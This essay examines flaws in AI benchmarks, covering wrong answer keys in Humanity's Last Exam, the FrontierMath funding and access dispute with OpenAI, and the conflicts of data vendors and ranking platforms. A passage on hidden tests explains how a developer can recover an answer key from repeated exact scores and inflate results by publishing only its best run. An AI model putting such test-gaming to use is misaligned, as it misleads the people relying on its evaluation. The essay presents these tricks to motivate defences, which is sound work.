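Human review lowers the share of questions with wrong keys only if reviewers reject those questions more often than sound ones. Suppose a third of the questions have wrong keys before review, and reviewers reject 80% of those and half of the sound ones. The share with wrong keys then falls to 17%. If reviewers instead judge clarity and difficulty without working out the answer, they may reject both kinds equally often, which would leave the share at a third.

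### What prize money adds

Prize money can increase the number of wrong keys that enter the filter. It may attract people who write many questions quickly. When several leading models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, but prize money can lead the writer to ignore this warning, because finding a mistake means losing the entry. Even a writer who rechecks may favor the original key, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiments favored their clients.

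Some features of HLE worked against this. Writers had to give their names and institutions, so a bad question could embarrass them. The organizers gave prizes to the questions they judged best, so winning one took more than defeating the models. But there were only 550 prizes, and a writer needed only an accepted question to become a coauthor.

FutureHouse, a research organization that audited part of the exam, blamed the incentive for the errors it found, but the filter alone could have produced many of them. Measuring the effect of the money would require comparing prize-winning questions with the rest, or paid writers with unpaid ones facing the same filter. None of the audits below does this. FrontierMath also pays its problem writers, but payment doesn't have to reward wrong answer keys. The effect depends on what writers must do to earn the money.

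### How many keys are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted 29 ± 3.7% of the answers to HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis. Its reviewers compared each answer and the writer's reasoning with the literature.

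FutureHouse's published examples vary in strength. One question is how long a single-dose ampule of medicine remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, citing a US pharmacy standard. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the standard as applying that limit to vials, and concluded that staff should use an ampule immediately. According to another key, adult snakeflies, which are predatory insects, have been seen feeding on nectar. FutureHouse could not find good evidence for this, which is a weaker objection than finding evidence against it. A third question is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the answer given is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, and that geochemists do not count it as part of the Earth's matter.

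FutureHouse had its own interest in the result because it builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. It noticed the errors while testing those agents on HLE, and each wrong answer it found in the key could excuse a low score. It also used its own tools in the audit and released a smaller set of questions that AI and human reviewers had validated. Agents built on similar tools may do well on that set partly because the tools helped to choose it.

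The organizers then ran their own check on biology, chemistry and health questions, and Phan and colleagues reported lower figures in a revised version of their paper. The organizers also had an interest in protecting their benchmark's reputation.

| Who checked | Questions | What counted as a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research directly contradicts the answer | 29% |
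| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree with the key, and one dissenter is not enough | About 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees with the key | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | The public set as a whole | Experts disagree with the key | 15.4% |

If one dissenting expert is enough to count an answer as disputed, the organizers' estimate rises from 18% to 25%, which accounts for seven of the eleven points between their estimate and FutureHouse's. The other four points could come from the choice of questions, the reviewers or FutureHouse's tools.

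None of these figures exactly measures the share of wrong answer keys. A lone dissenter may be mistaken, so counting every dissent overstates the problem. Ignoring lone dissenters can understate it, because only one reviewer may know enough to see the error in a very specialized question. Phan and colleagues also point out that experts often disagree about complex health topics. That may excuse the question writers, but the disputed questions are still flawed, because HLE required answers that specialists would accept as unambiguous, and a model that gives the other defensible answer is marked wrong.

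If 15% of the keys were wrong, which is the organizers' lowest figure, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 85%. A model could score higher only by matching wrong keys, through luck, shared misconceptions or training on the public answers.

### How scores changed after correction

Zhai and colleagues published their corrected version of the exam in February 2026. They work at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, and some of them are on the team that builds its Qwen models. They too had a conflict of interest, because Qwen models were among those they scored, but they released the revised questions so that others could check the changes.

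Outside specialists first judged whether each question, answer and explanation was valid. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the specialists' judgments alongside the models' answers. This review confirmed 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and internal experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The other 689 remained uncertain.

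These numbers do not mean that almost three-quarters of the exam was wrong, because some revisions corrected only the writer's explanation, which doesn't affect scores, and others fixed notation. Zhai and colleagues limited repairs to mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought experts could settle the answer. The checkers often classed questions in other fields as uncertain because they could not resolve them.

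The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions, in percent. "Changed questions" are those where the revision altered the question or the answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
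| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Scores rose by about 8 to 12 points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the changed questions. If the original and corrected totals cover the same questions, these gains imply that roughly a quarter of the questions were changed.

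Every model also scored higher on the changed questions, after correction, than on the corrected exam as a whole. GPT-5.2 scored 52.5% on the changed questions and 43.3% on the whole exam. The calculation about the filter predicts this pattern, since a sound question had to be hard for models to be included and a question with a wrong key did not. Another possible explanation is that the repair process moved some keys toward the answers that models tend to give, because it used models to suggest corrections and showed them earlier model responses. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

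Correcting HLE's faulty keys did not change the order of these seven models, and Qwen's gain of 8.2 points was among the smaller ones, so the results show no sign that Alibaba's researchers favored their own model. But anyone who used the uncorrected scores to judge how far AI remained from expert knowledge would have underestimated the models.

Errors in the answer key also distorted the results on overconfidence. Models taking HLE state how confident they are, and the *Nature* article reported that they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. But a model that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On the changed questions, correcting the key reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy, from 63 to 28. On the whole exam it fell from 45 to 36, so most of the overconfidence remained.

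### Paying writers when other experts agree

A benchmark can reward question writers when another specialist independently reaches the same answer, rather than when models fail. David Rein and colleagues introduced this design in 2023 with GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Their writers earned bonuses when other experts in the field answered correctly, and when skilled people from other fields failed despite having access to the web. The first bonus gave writers a financial reason to supply a correct answer key, and the second rewarded difficulty.

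The earlier formula also shows how much an independent expert helps. Suppose a third of the keys are wrong after the model filter, and the expert agrees with 65% of the correct keys (about the accuracy of GPQA's experts) and 10% of the wrong ones. If the organizers keep only the questions where the expert agrees with the key, the share of wrong keys drops from 33% to 7%. Requiring two experts to agree with the key independently would reduce it to about 1%.

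However, one expert would eliminate 35% of the sound questions in this example, and two would eliminate 58%. These would mainly be the hardest questions, which a benchmark of this kind most needs. Writers who want the bonus also have a reason to choose topics that their colleagues know well.

Comparing the answer key with a second expert's answer catches calculation errors, misread sources and ambiguous wording, because the second expert is unlikely to make the same error or read an ambiguous sentence the same way. This check does not catch misconceptions shared by a whole field. It also requires an expert who has not seen the key, and there may be no such person for the most obscure HLE questions.

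### Flagging suspect questions with statistics

Organizers can look for bad questions in the models' own results, without asking an expert about every item. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common practice of summarizing a model's performance with an average score. This makes sense if the benchmark measures a single ability. They show that under this assumption the results should follow the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

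1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *z*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the question's difficulty. A more able model then has a better chance on every question, so success on any one question should go along with success on the others and with a high total score.

Wrong keys can reverse this pattern. If four models score 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% on a benchmark, the top two might get a sound question of medium difficulty right and the bottom two might get it wrong. But if the key contains a common mistake, the bottom two may make that mistake and receive the point, while the top two give the right answer and lose it. Scores on this question then correlate negatively with total scores, so the method flags the question for an expert.

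Truong and colleagues combined three such signals and tried them on nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed problems in up to 84% of the flagged questions. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. It can also reveal faults in the grading program, which a reviewer who reads only the question and key would miss.

The gain can be large when many models have similar scores. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest to second after other researchers removed the invalid questions. Truong and colleagues tested their signals on 997 GSM8K questions, including 88 that those researchers had already identified as invalid. The signals found bad questions faster than simpler methods, but no single signal found them all.

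The method is least useful right after a filter like HLE's. If every model fails a question, the results don't vary, so there is no correlation to calculate. The models in the original HLE results scored between 2.7% and 8.5%, so most questions gave little information of this kind. The method becomes more useful as models improve and their results start to differ.

Statistics can also flag good questions. A weaker model trained on more classical texts might beat a stronger one at translating an ancient inscription, and the negative correlation would then reflect a separate skill. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that their signals depend on the assumption that a test measures a single ability, which is doubtful for an exam covering more than a hundred subjects. An expert therefore has to make the final decision about each flagged question.

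### Rechecking by a different group

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026) used model results to choose which questions experts should recheck in *BioEVAL*, a bioengineering benchmark by 22 research groups published that September. Each of its 380 multiple-choice questions had already passed an expert review within the group that wrote it and a central quality check. After testing 21 models, the organizers took the 20 questions that the fewest models answered correctly and the 20 that every model answered correctly. They shuffled the two sets together and sent them to experts across the groups without revealing which questions were which. The experts cast 231 votes, with a median of five per question.

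Reviewers recommended changing or removing 16 of the 20 hardest questions, compared with 5 of the 20 easiest. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.0012). They often attributed the models' failures to ambiguous phrasing, vague superlatives such as "least important," or more than one defensible answer, rather than to the knowledge required. If the organizers had set out to build a benchmark from questions the models got wrong, as HLE's did, most of the 20 hardest would have been faulty despite two earlier rounds of checking.

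Mixing in the easy questions was a good precaution, because reviewers who knew that models had failed a question might have looked harder for faults in it. The easy questions also gave the organizers a baseline, and the 5 that needed changes show that a question can be flawed even when every model's answer matches the key.

Ye and colleagues withheld all 21 questions and recalculated the scores on the other 359. This raised scores, because most of the withheld questions were ones nearly every model had missed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model, scored 90% on the retained questions. If it had missed almost all of the withheld hard ones, its score on the full set would have been about 87%.

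Reviewers from other groups find ambiguous wording that the author misses, and they have less reason to defend the question. But the audit covered only 40 of the easiest and hardest questions, not the other 340. If those needed changes as often as the easiest questions did, about 85 flawed questions would remain in the benchmark. A majority vote can also overrule the one specialist who understands a question, so the organizers need to read the reviewers' reasons as well as count their votes.

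## Sponsors who own the questions, and questions kept hidden

FrontierMath is a collection of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test AI models. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems secret so that developers cannot train on them. But one developer, OpenAI, paid for the collection and can see most of the problems and solutions. This arrangement caused a public dispute in January 2025, a month after OpenAI used FrontierMath to promote a new model.

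### How the dispute began

The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot version of the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders, and OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns these problems, as clients usually own commissioned work. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

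Epoch says it asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024. Permission had not come by then, and the paper Epoch published that month named no sponsor. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a chart showing that o3 had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch had received permission shortly before the announcement, and that day it added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The line did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

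More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most reportedly assumed that only Epoch would use them. In January an Epoch contractor complained in an online post that many contributors knew nothing about OpenAI's role. This was partly because of the contract, but the contract did allow Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch told only some of them and did not name the company.

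Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in a reply quoted in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025). Besiroglu acknowledged that OpenAI could see a large fraction of the problems and solutions, but said it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Besiroglu also mentioned a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote that the team was still developing this set, and Epoch said later that month that it was finalizing 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the statements of those problems but not the solutions. So when OpenAI announced its score, Epoch had no finished holdout set to check it against.

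### Three complaints

Critics objected that Epoch had hidden its sponsor, that OpenAI could see the answer key, and that nobody else had checked the o3 score. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others.

Hiding the sponsor mainly wronged the mathematicians who contributed, some of whom might have refused to work for an AI developer. Besiroglu acknowledged that Epoch should have insisted on being open with them, and Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part. OpenAI agreed to disclosure only just before it announced its own score. With earlier disclosure, readers would have known that the company reporting the record had paid for the test, though o3's grades would have been the same.

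Access to the answers, by contrast, could have raised the score. The verbal agreement ruled out training on the problems, but a developer can also use them to compare trial versions of a model and keep whichever changes help. Nat McAleese of OpenAI also denied this, writing on X that the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. The timing gives the denial some support, because Epoch announced the benchmark only six weeks before OpenAI announced o3. However, OpenAI could have received problems earlier, and outsiders could not check how it had used them. Meyer asked whether OpenAI had used its access in training o3, but the company had not answered by publication.

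OpenAI had tested and graded o3 itself. Glazer thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it without its own evaluation. Epoch published that evaluation on April 18, 2025, and o3 scored about 10%, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3*.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used better supporting software, allowed more computing time per problem, or used a different set of problems. An early version of the benchmark had 180 problems, while Epoch tested o3 on 290.

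The different problem sets probably explain only part of the gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means solving about 45. If nearly all of those 180 are among the later 290, solving the same 45 would already give a score of about 16% on the larger set.

Computing power and the version of the model probably account for much of the rest. *Nobody’s Perfect* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said on a livestream that o3 passed 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings," and that Epoch concluded this version used more computing power than the one OpenAI later released. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. The gap is therefore weak evidence of cheating, but it shows how misleading a headline score can be when the developer chooses the settings. A commenter on *Don’t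 over-update on FrontierMath results* found it exhausting that the same thing happened with a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch 11%.

### What OpenAI can see now

Epoch AI improved its disclosure but did not end OpenAI's access. Epoch states on its benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to a subset of the problems, and it links to a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch also reports models' results separately for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and those Epoch holds out.

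The economist Paul Romer argued in early 2025, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, that the planned holdout set would not be good enough. He wanted a test on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen, but OpenAI owned the statements of all the problems. A company that has a problem's statement can hire specialists to solve it. Even at two days each, 50 problems would take only 100 days of work.

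Epoch partly addressed this objection when it added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, to the 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3. For 20 of the Tier 4 problems, it withholds both the statements and the solutions. The table shows the problem counts as of early 2026, excluding the 12 problems that Epoch has made public. The figures come from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, with the number of held-out problems calculated by subtraction.

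| Problems | Number | OpenAI has the statements | OpenAI has the solutions | Solved by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, shared | 237 | Yes | Yes | 52% |
| Tiers 1–3, held out | 53 | Yes | No | 42% |
| Tier 4, shared | 28 | Yes | Yes | 25% |
| Tier 4, held out | 20 | No | No | 55% |

If access to the solutions had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, it should have done better on the shared problems than on the held-out ones. It did better on the shared problems in Tiers 1–3 and worse in Tier 4, but neither difference was statistically significant. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out group.

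These results are evidence against a large advantage, but a moderate one could easily go undetected. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, a difference would have to reach about 15 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The comparison also assumes that the shared and held-out problems are equally hard. A holdout set can show that a developer memorized the answers wholesale, but it needs to be large to detect subtler help.

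### How a hidden test works

A hidden test's questions are only as secure as the people and computers that handle them. Whoever stores the questions and answer key can leak them or favor one developer. Secrecy often begins to fail at the next step, when someone puts the questions to the model.

A developer that runs the test on its own computers needs the questions, and if it also grades the responses, it needs the answer key. OpenAI was in this position with o3. An evaluator can keep the answer key private by running the model through the developer's online service, as Epoch usually does, but the questions still reach the developer's servers. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the developer could record every question sent this way and later include it in training data.

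For data security, Epoch tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 through a different company's servers. But in a 2025 comparison of three costly model settings, it had to enter the Tier 4 problems into the developers' own web apps because no other access was available. A problem that Epoch has withheld from OpenAI may therefore still reach OpenAI's computers when Epoch tests an OpenAI model, although Epoch keeps the answer key.

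The safest arrangement is for the developer to give the evaluator a copy of the model to run on a computer the developer cannot access. The developer then learns only what the evaluator chooses to report. But the developer must trust the evaluator with a model that may have cost a great deal to build.

#### Learning from repeated scores

Developers can work out the answers to a hidden test from scores alone. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the host reports the exact total after each submission. A developer submits a set of answers, then changes the answer to one question and submits again. If the total rises by one, the new answer is correct, and if it falls by one, the old answer was. After at most 101 submissions, the developer knows the entire answer key.

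This trick is less useful when answers are long numbers or formulas, because a wrong guess reveals little. But a developer can still benefit from luck by submitting many versions of a model. Suppose ten versions would each solve 25% of problems like these in the long run. On a 180-problem test, chance would typically move each score about three points up or down. If the versions' results vary independently, the best of the ten would score about 30% on average. A developer that publishes only that score gains about five points without improving the model.

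The host can limit the number of submissions, report rounded scores, or keep a second hidden set for the final result. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, scores contestants on one set while they work and uses a different hidden set to decide the final ranking. A host can also require developers to agree, before they see any scores, to publish all of them.

### Neutral scoring by the US government

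US agencies faced similar problems with speech recognition decades ago. In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that researchers in the field behaved more like mad inventors than scientists. In the mid-1980s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began having the groups it funded compete on shared tasks. Charles Wayne managed the program, and the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, scored the results.

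The groups knew the rules in advance and received recordings for training, more recordings for practice tests, and the scoring program. For the real test, NIST sent everyone the same new recordings without transcripts. Each group ran its own system and returned the output by a deadline, and NIST compared it with the correct transcripts. Groups could dispute a transcript before NIST issued the final scores, and then they met to compare results and methods. Developers thus did not hold the answer key or grade their own output, but NIST did have to trust them not to tune their systems by listening to the test recordings.

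In 1992 NIST extended the approach to written text with the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which tests search systems. Nobody can mark every relevant document in a huge collection beforehand, so NIST collects the top results from the participating systems and has its own assessors judge them. The assessors do not know which system found which document.

NIST went further with its Face Recognition Vendor Test, which Truong and colleagues use as a case study. Companies submit their software, and NIST tests it on images it keeps secret, often even after the evaluation ends. In the 2006 test, NIST ran every company's software on the same images in the same computing environment. NIST publishes detailed reports, including analyses of how errors differ between demographic groups. Truong and colleagues attribute NIST's credibility partly to its lack of a commercial stake in the results.

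DARPA was also a sponsor, but it did not compete. It wanted to know which research groups' methods worked, so an inflated score could lead it to fund the wrong group. It had some reason to want its program to look successful, but no reason to favor one group's system over another's. OpenAI, by contrast, sponsored a test on which its own models competed with other companies' models.

A government agency could play this role for today's AI models. *Benchmarking is Broken* suggests NIST or MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, as hosts, funded by submission fees and public money. The main difficulty is that developers may be unwilling to hand over their most valuable models, and that testing through their online services would expose the questions.

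### Errors that outsiders cannot find

FrontierMath also shows the drawback of secrecy. Each problem had passed a review by another mathematician, but Epoch AI reported in an early account that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. It planned to expand expert review and a bounty program for errors.

On May 11, 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. After a human review, Epoch released version 2 on June 12. It had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

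If both reviews counted similar errors, the first estimate was about eight times too low. This may be because the early reviewers followed the authors' solutions instead of working the problems independently.

The errors made AI look weaker. Before the audit, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. It estimated that repeated runs of those models would never raise the figure above 70%. The audit later found errors in 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, leaving 57% without known errors. The two 57% figures may match by coincidence, since a model can sometimes get credit on a faulty problem. Even so, errors in the answer key probably explain part of the models' apparent limit.

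Every model scored higher on version 2, while the rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, even though Anthropic lacked OpenAI's exclusive access. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, which means the model missed about one of that tier's 41 private problems. The best models now score far above the disputed 25%, and FrontierMath can do little to distinguish them.

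Humanity's Last Exam has public questions, so FutureHouse could look for wrong answers in the key without asking permission, and it published its audit in the same year as the exam. FrontierMath's errors lasted 19 months. A competing developer that suspected an error in the key could not look at the solution, while OpenAI could compare its model's answers with most of the solutions and had a better chance of telling whether the key or the model was wrong.

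Secrecy can also hide faults in the grading program. In January 2026, Epoch found that its grader had mishandled one Tier 4 problem, and that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved it without getting credit. Epoch regraded the old responses and published the change. It handled this well, but readers had to rely on Epoch to notice the error.

Hiding a problem also does not guarantee that its solution is new. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint.

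### Publishing the design but not the questions

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content includes the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching responses to the key, and the method of combining the results into a score. The design is the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the US college admissions test, as the example to follow. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes what the test covers and how well scores predict university grades. Outside specialists can therefore dispute whether the SAT measures anything useful, even though they can't see the current questions. Truong and colleagues add that AI benchmarks need to replace their hidden questions regularly, because AI models may encounter them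 repeatedly.

One argument for secrecy draws on economic models of people who try to game an evaluation. In Braverman and Garg (2020), an evaluator sorts people who can pay to change how they appear, and sorting them partly at random gives the best result once those costs are counted. In Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), workers are paid according to several measures, and they spread their effort across them if they dislike risk and don't know how much each will count. A developer that doesn't know what a test will contain may likewise try to improve its model broadly.

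However, these models assume the evaluator wants an accurate result. They justify hiding questions from the developer, but not trusting an evaluator that profits from a particular score. Secrecy makes it easier for such an evaluator to favor someone. Truong and colleagues recognize this danger, especially when a company that sells training data also runs a private ranking.

Publishing the design would not expose wrong answer keys either. FrontierMath published its testing method, code and sample problems, and still had errors in 42% of its problems. The proposal is also unclear about grading, because Truong and colleagues list scoring criteria among the things to publish but count the rule for matching a response to the answer key as content to hide. Publishing that rule seems safer where possible, because it lets outsiders find faults in the grader without revealing any answers.

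Independent experts could audit a hidden benchmark confidentially. They would receive a random sample of the questions, solve them without seeing the answer key, and publish how often their answers differ from it. If 42% of the answers in the key are faulty, a sample of 20 questions would include about eight with faulty answers. Random selection is not enough, since Epoch's early estimate also came from a random sample. The experts have to solve the problems themselves, which for FrontierMath could take days per problem.

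### Publishing everything after a delay

*Benchmarking is Broken* introduced PeerBench, the testing scheme with delayed release, in 2025 along with a working prototype.

A contributor writes a test and a program that scores the responses. The contributor first commits to both by submitting a hash, a short string of characters computed from the files. Nobody can work out the test from the hash, but changing even one character of the files would produce a different hash, so the contributor cannot secretly change how the responses are scored after seeing them.

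Each registered model then takes the test once. The platform randomly assigns at least three reviewers, who see small portions of the test as images and rate its quality from −1 to 2. When the platform retires the test, it publishes the questions, responses, scores and reviews, and never uses that test for a new score. Anyone can then look for errors in the answer key and check the files against the hash.

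A model's overall score is a weighted average of its results. The weight of each test is

max(0, 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × min(2, reputation / 100))

where *quality* is the reviewers' average rating and *reputation* is the contributor's standing on the platform. A test with a quality of 2 from a contributor with a reputation of 200 gets the maximum weight of 2. If the same contributor submits a test that reviewers rate 0, it still gets a weight of 0.6. A respected contributor's poor test would thus count for almost a third as much as an excellent one. The formula is only a first version, which the designers say could change.

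In PeerBench, the same contributor writes the test, supplies the answer key, collects the models' responses and computes the scores. To guard against cheating, reviewers later rerun some of the scoring, and participants would put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat. The hash prevents a contributor from changing the key later, but not from choosing questions that favor one model or giving them to its developer in advance. The designers hope to detect this by comparing scores across contributors, but that could also cast suspicion on an honest contributor whose test measures an unusual skill.

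The review system may discourage useful disagreement. Reviewers gain reputation when their ratings match the consensus, and they can see the other reviews of the same test. A specialist who notices an error everyone else missed would lose reputation for rating the test low.

Questions can also leak from one model to the next. If a developer's first model takes a test through the developer's own servers, the developer could train a second model on the questions while the test is still in use. The designers acknowledge this and say the fairest method is to write the questions before the models come out, test all the models at once, and then discard the questions. They plan to offer such synchronized rounds, but in the prototype they give priority to scoring new models immediately.

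Discarding questions makes most sense when they are easy to write. FrontierMath would need hundreds of new problems from research mathematicians each time if it replaced them after every round. PeerBench's delayed publication would still suit FrontierMath once a set of problems stops being useful. With models scoring near 100%, publishing the old problems would sacrifice little and would let outsiders check the answer keys and the 2026 corrections, but Epoch would need OpenAI's permission under the 2025 terms.

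### Questions without an answer key

Epoch's newer benchmarks avoid secret answer keys by using problems that nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a set of open problems, proposed by working mathematicians, whose solutions a computer could verify. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced another set in September, made up of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker.

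*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test with no answer key for a sponsor to leak, and outsiders can inspect the questions without spoiling it. Every model gets the same 68 problems and a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%.

People still make decisions that affect the result. Bloom chose the 68 problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty, and someone had to translate them into Lean correctly. Once a solution is published, later models may learn it, so organizers have to keep finding new problems. No proof checker can verify a legal essay or medical advice, so for those the evaluator has to choose between hiding the questions and letting outsiders check them.

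## Companies that rank AI models and sell services to their makers

Some companies sell services to the developers whose AI models they rank. Scale AI, the training-data vendor that helped organize Humanity's Last Exam, publishes rankings called SEAL, using private questions and its own expert graders. Arena, which runs the best-known ranking of chatbots, sells detailed evaluations to developers and other businesses. One developer had paid for FrontierMath's questions, whereas a ranking company may have several customers that compete with one another, and it also ranks developers that pay it nothing.

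This business could distort a ranking in three ways. The company could favor its customers, for instance by choosing tasks that suit their models. It could write a test that resembles the data it sells. If it sells thousands of worked legal problems and then writes a legal test in the same style, developers that bought the problems have an advantage. It could also give some developers more practice on the test, for instance by letting them try out many unreleased models. The second and third problems can arise even when everyone at the company acts in good faith.

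### The case against rankings by data vendors

In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) argue that companies selling training data should not also rank the models trained on it. Maini worked at DatologyAI, which helps developers select training data, so the paper has its own tie to the industry. The table lists the argument's premises and the evidence for each.

| Premise | Evidence |
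|---|---|
| The vendor does business with developers it ranks | Scale AI had OpenAI and Cohere as customers and ranked their models |
| It therefore designs tests that suit its customers | No direct test |
| Its test questions resemble the training data it sold | No direct test, but an experiment with Chatbot Arena data, described below, shows how much such overlap could help |
| Its graders prefer models trained on their own work | A simulation with AI models in place of human graders |
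| These biases change published rankings | Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in SEAL |

In the simulation, GPT-4o stood in for the staff of one imaginary vendor and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of another. Bansal and Maini chose these models because they had almost equal scores on Chatbot Arena. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions. Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both copies respond to 805 new queries. GPT-4o and Claude each judged which copy's response to each query was better.

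The choice of judge decided which model came first. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers in 50.7% of comparisons, while Claude preferred that copy in only 39.1%. In ranking points, the copy led by 7 when GPT-4o judged and trailed by 81 when Claude did.

Bansal and Maini also calculated a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggested that the two may judge differently. The calculation can't support that, because both figures come from the same 93 comparisons. Every vote that one copy loses goes to the other, so the percentages differ only because their divisors do. With two judges and no neutral one, the experiment measures how much the judges disagree but can't show which of them is biased. If the two copies were equally good, GPT-4o would be nearly unbiased and Claude would account for almost the whole gap.

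The effect may also be smaller at a real vendor, because it has many graders with different tastes and a developer usually mixes their work with other data. But a vendor may train its staff to write in one house style, which would make their preferences more alike. A direct test would have the vendor's graders and outside graders judge the same unlabeled responses, some from models trained on the vendor's data and some from other models.

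Bansal and Maini want evaluators to publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" and suggest internal barriers like those between departments at banks. A barrier could stop the sales team from influencing the choice of questions, but graders would still prefer familiar answers unless the vendor also hired one group of people to write training data and another to grade.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later operated as LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that model *i* beats model *j* as

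*π*ᵢ / (*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ)

where *π* is a model's strength. Arena converts the strengths to points. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning about 52%.

On Chatbot Arena, the public writes the questions and grades the answers without seeing the models' names, which separates the operator from both tasks more than most benchmarks do. Bansal and Maini point out that a voter can get around the anonymity by asking a model who made it. The operator still decides which models appear, how often they appear, when to retire them and which scores to publish. The dispute over Chatbot Arena concerns those decisions.

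### Private tests and published scores

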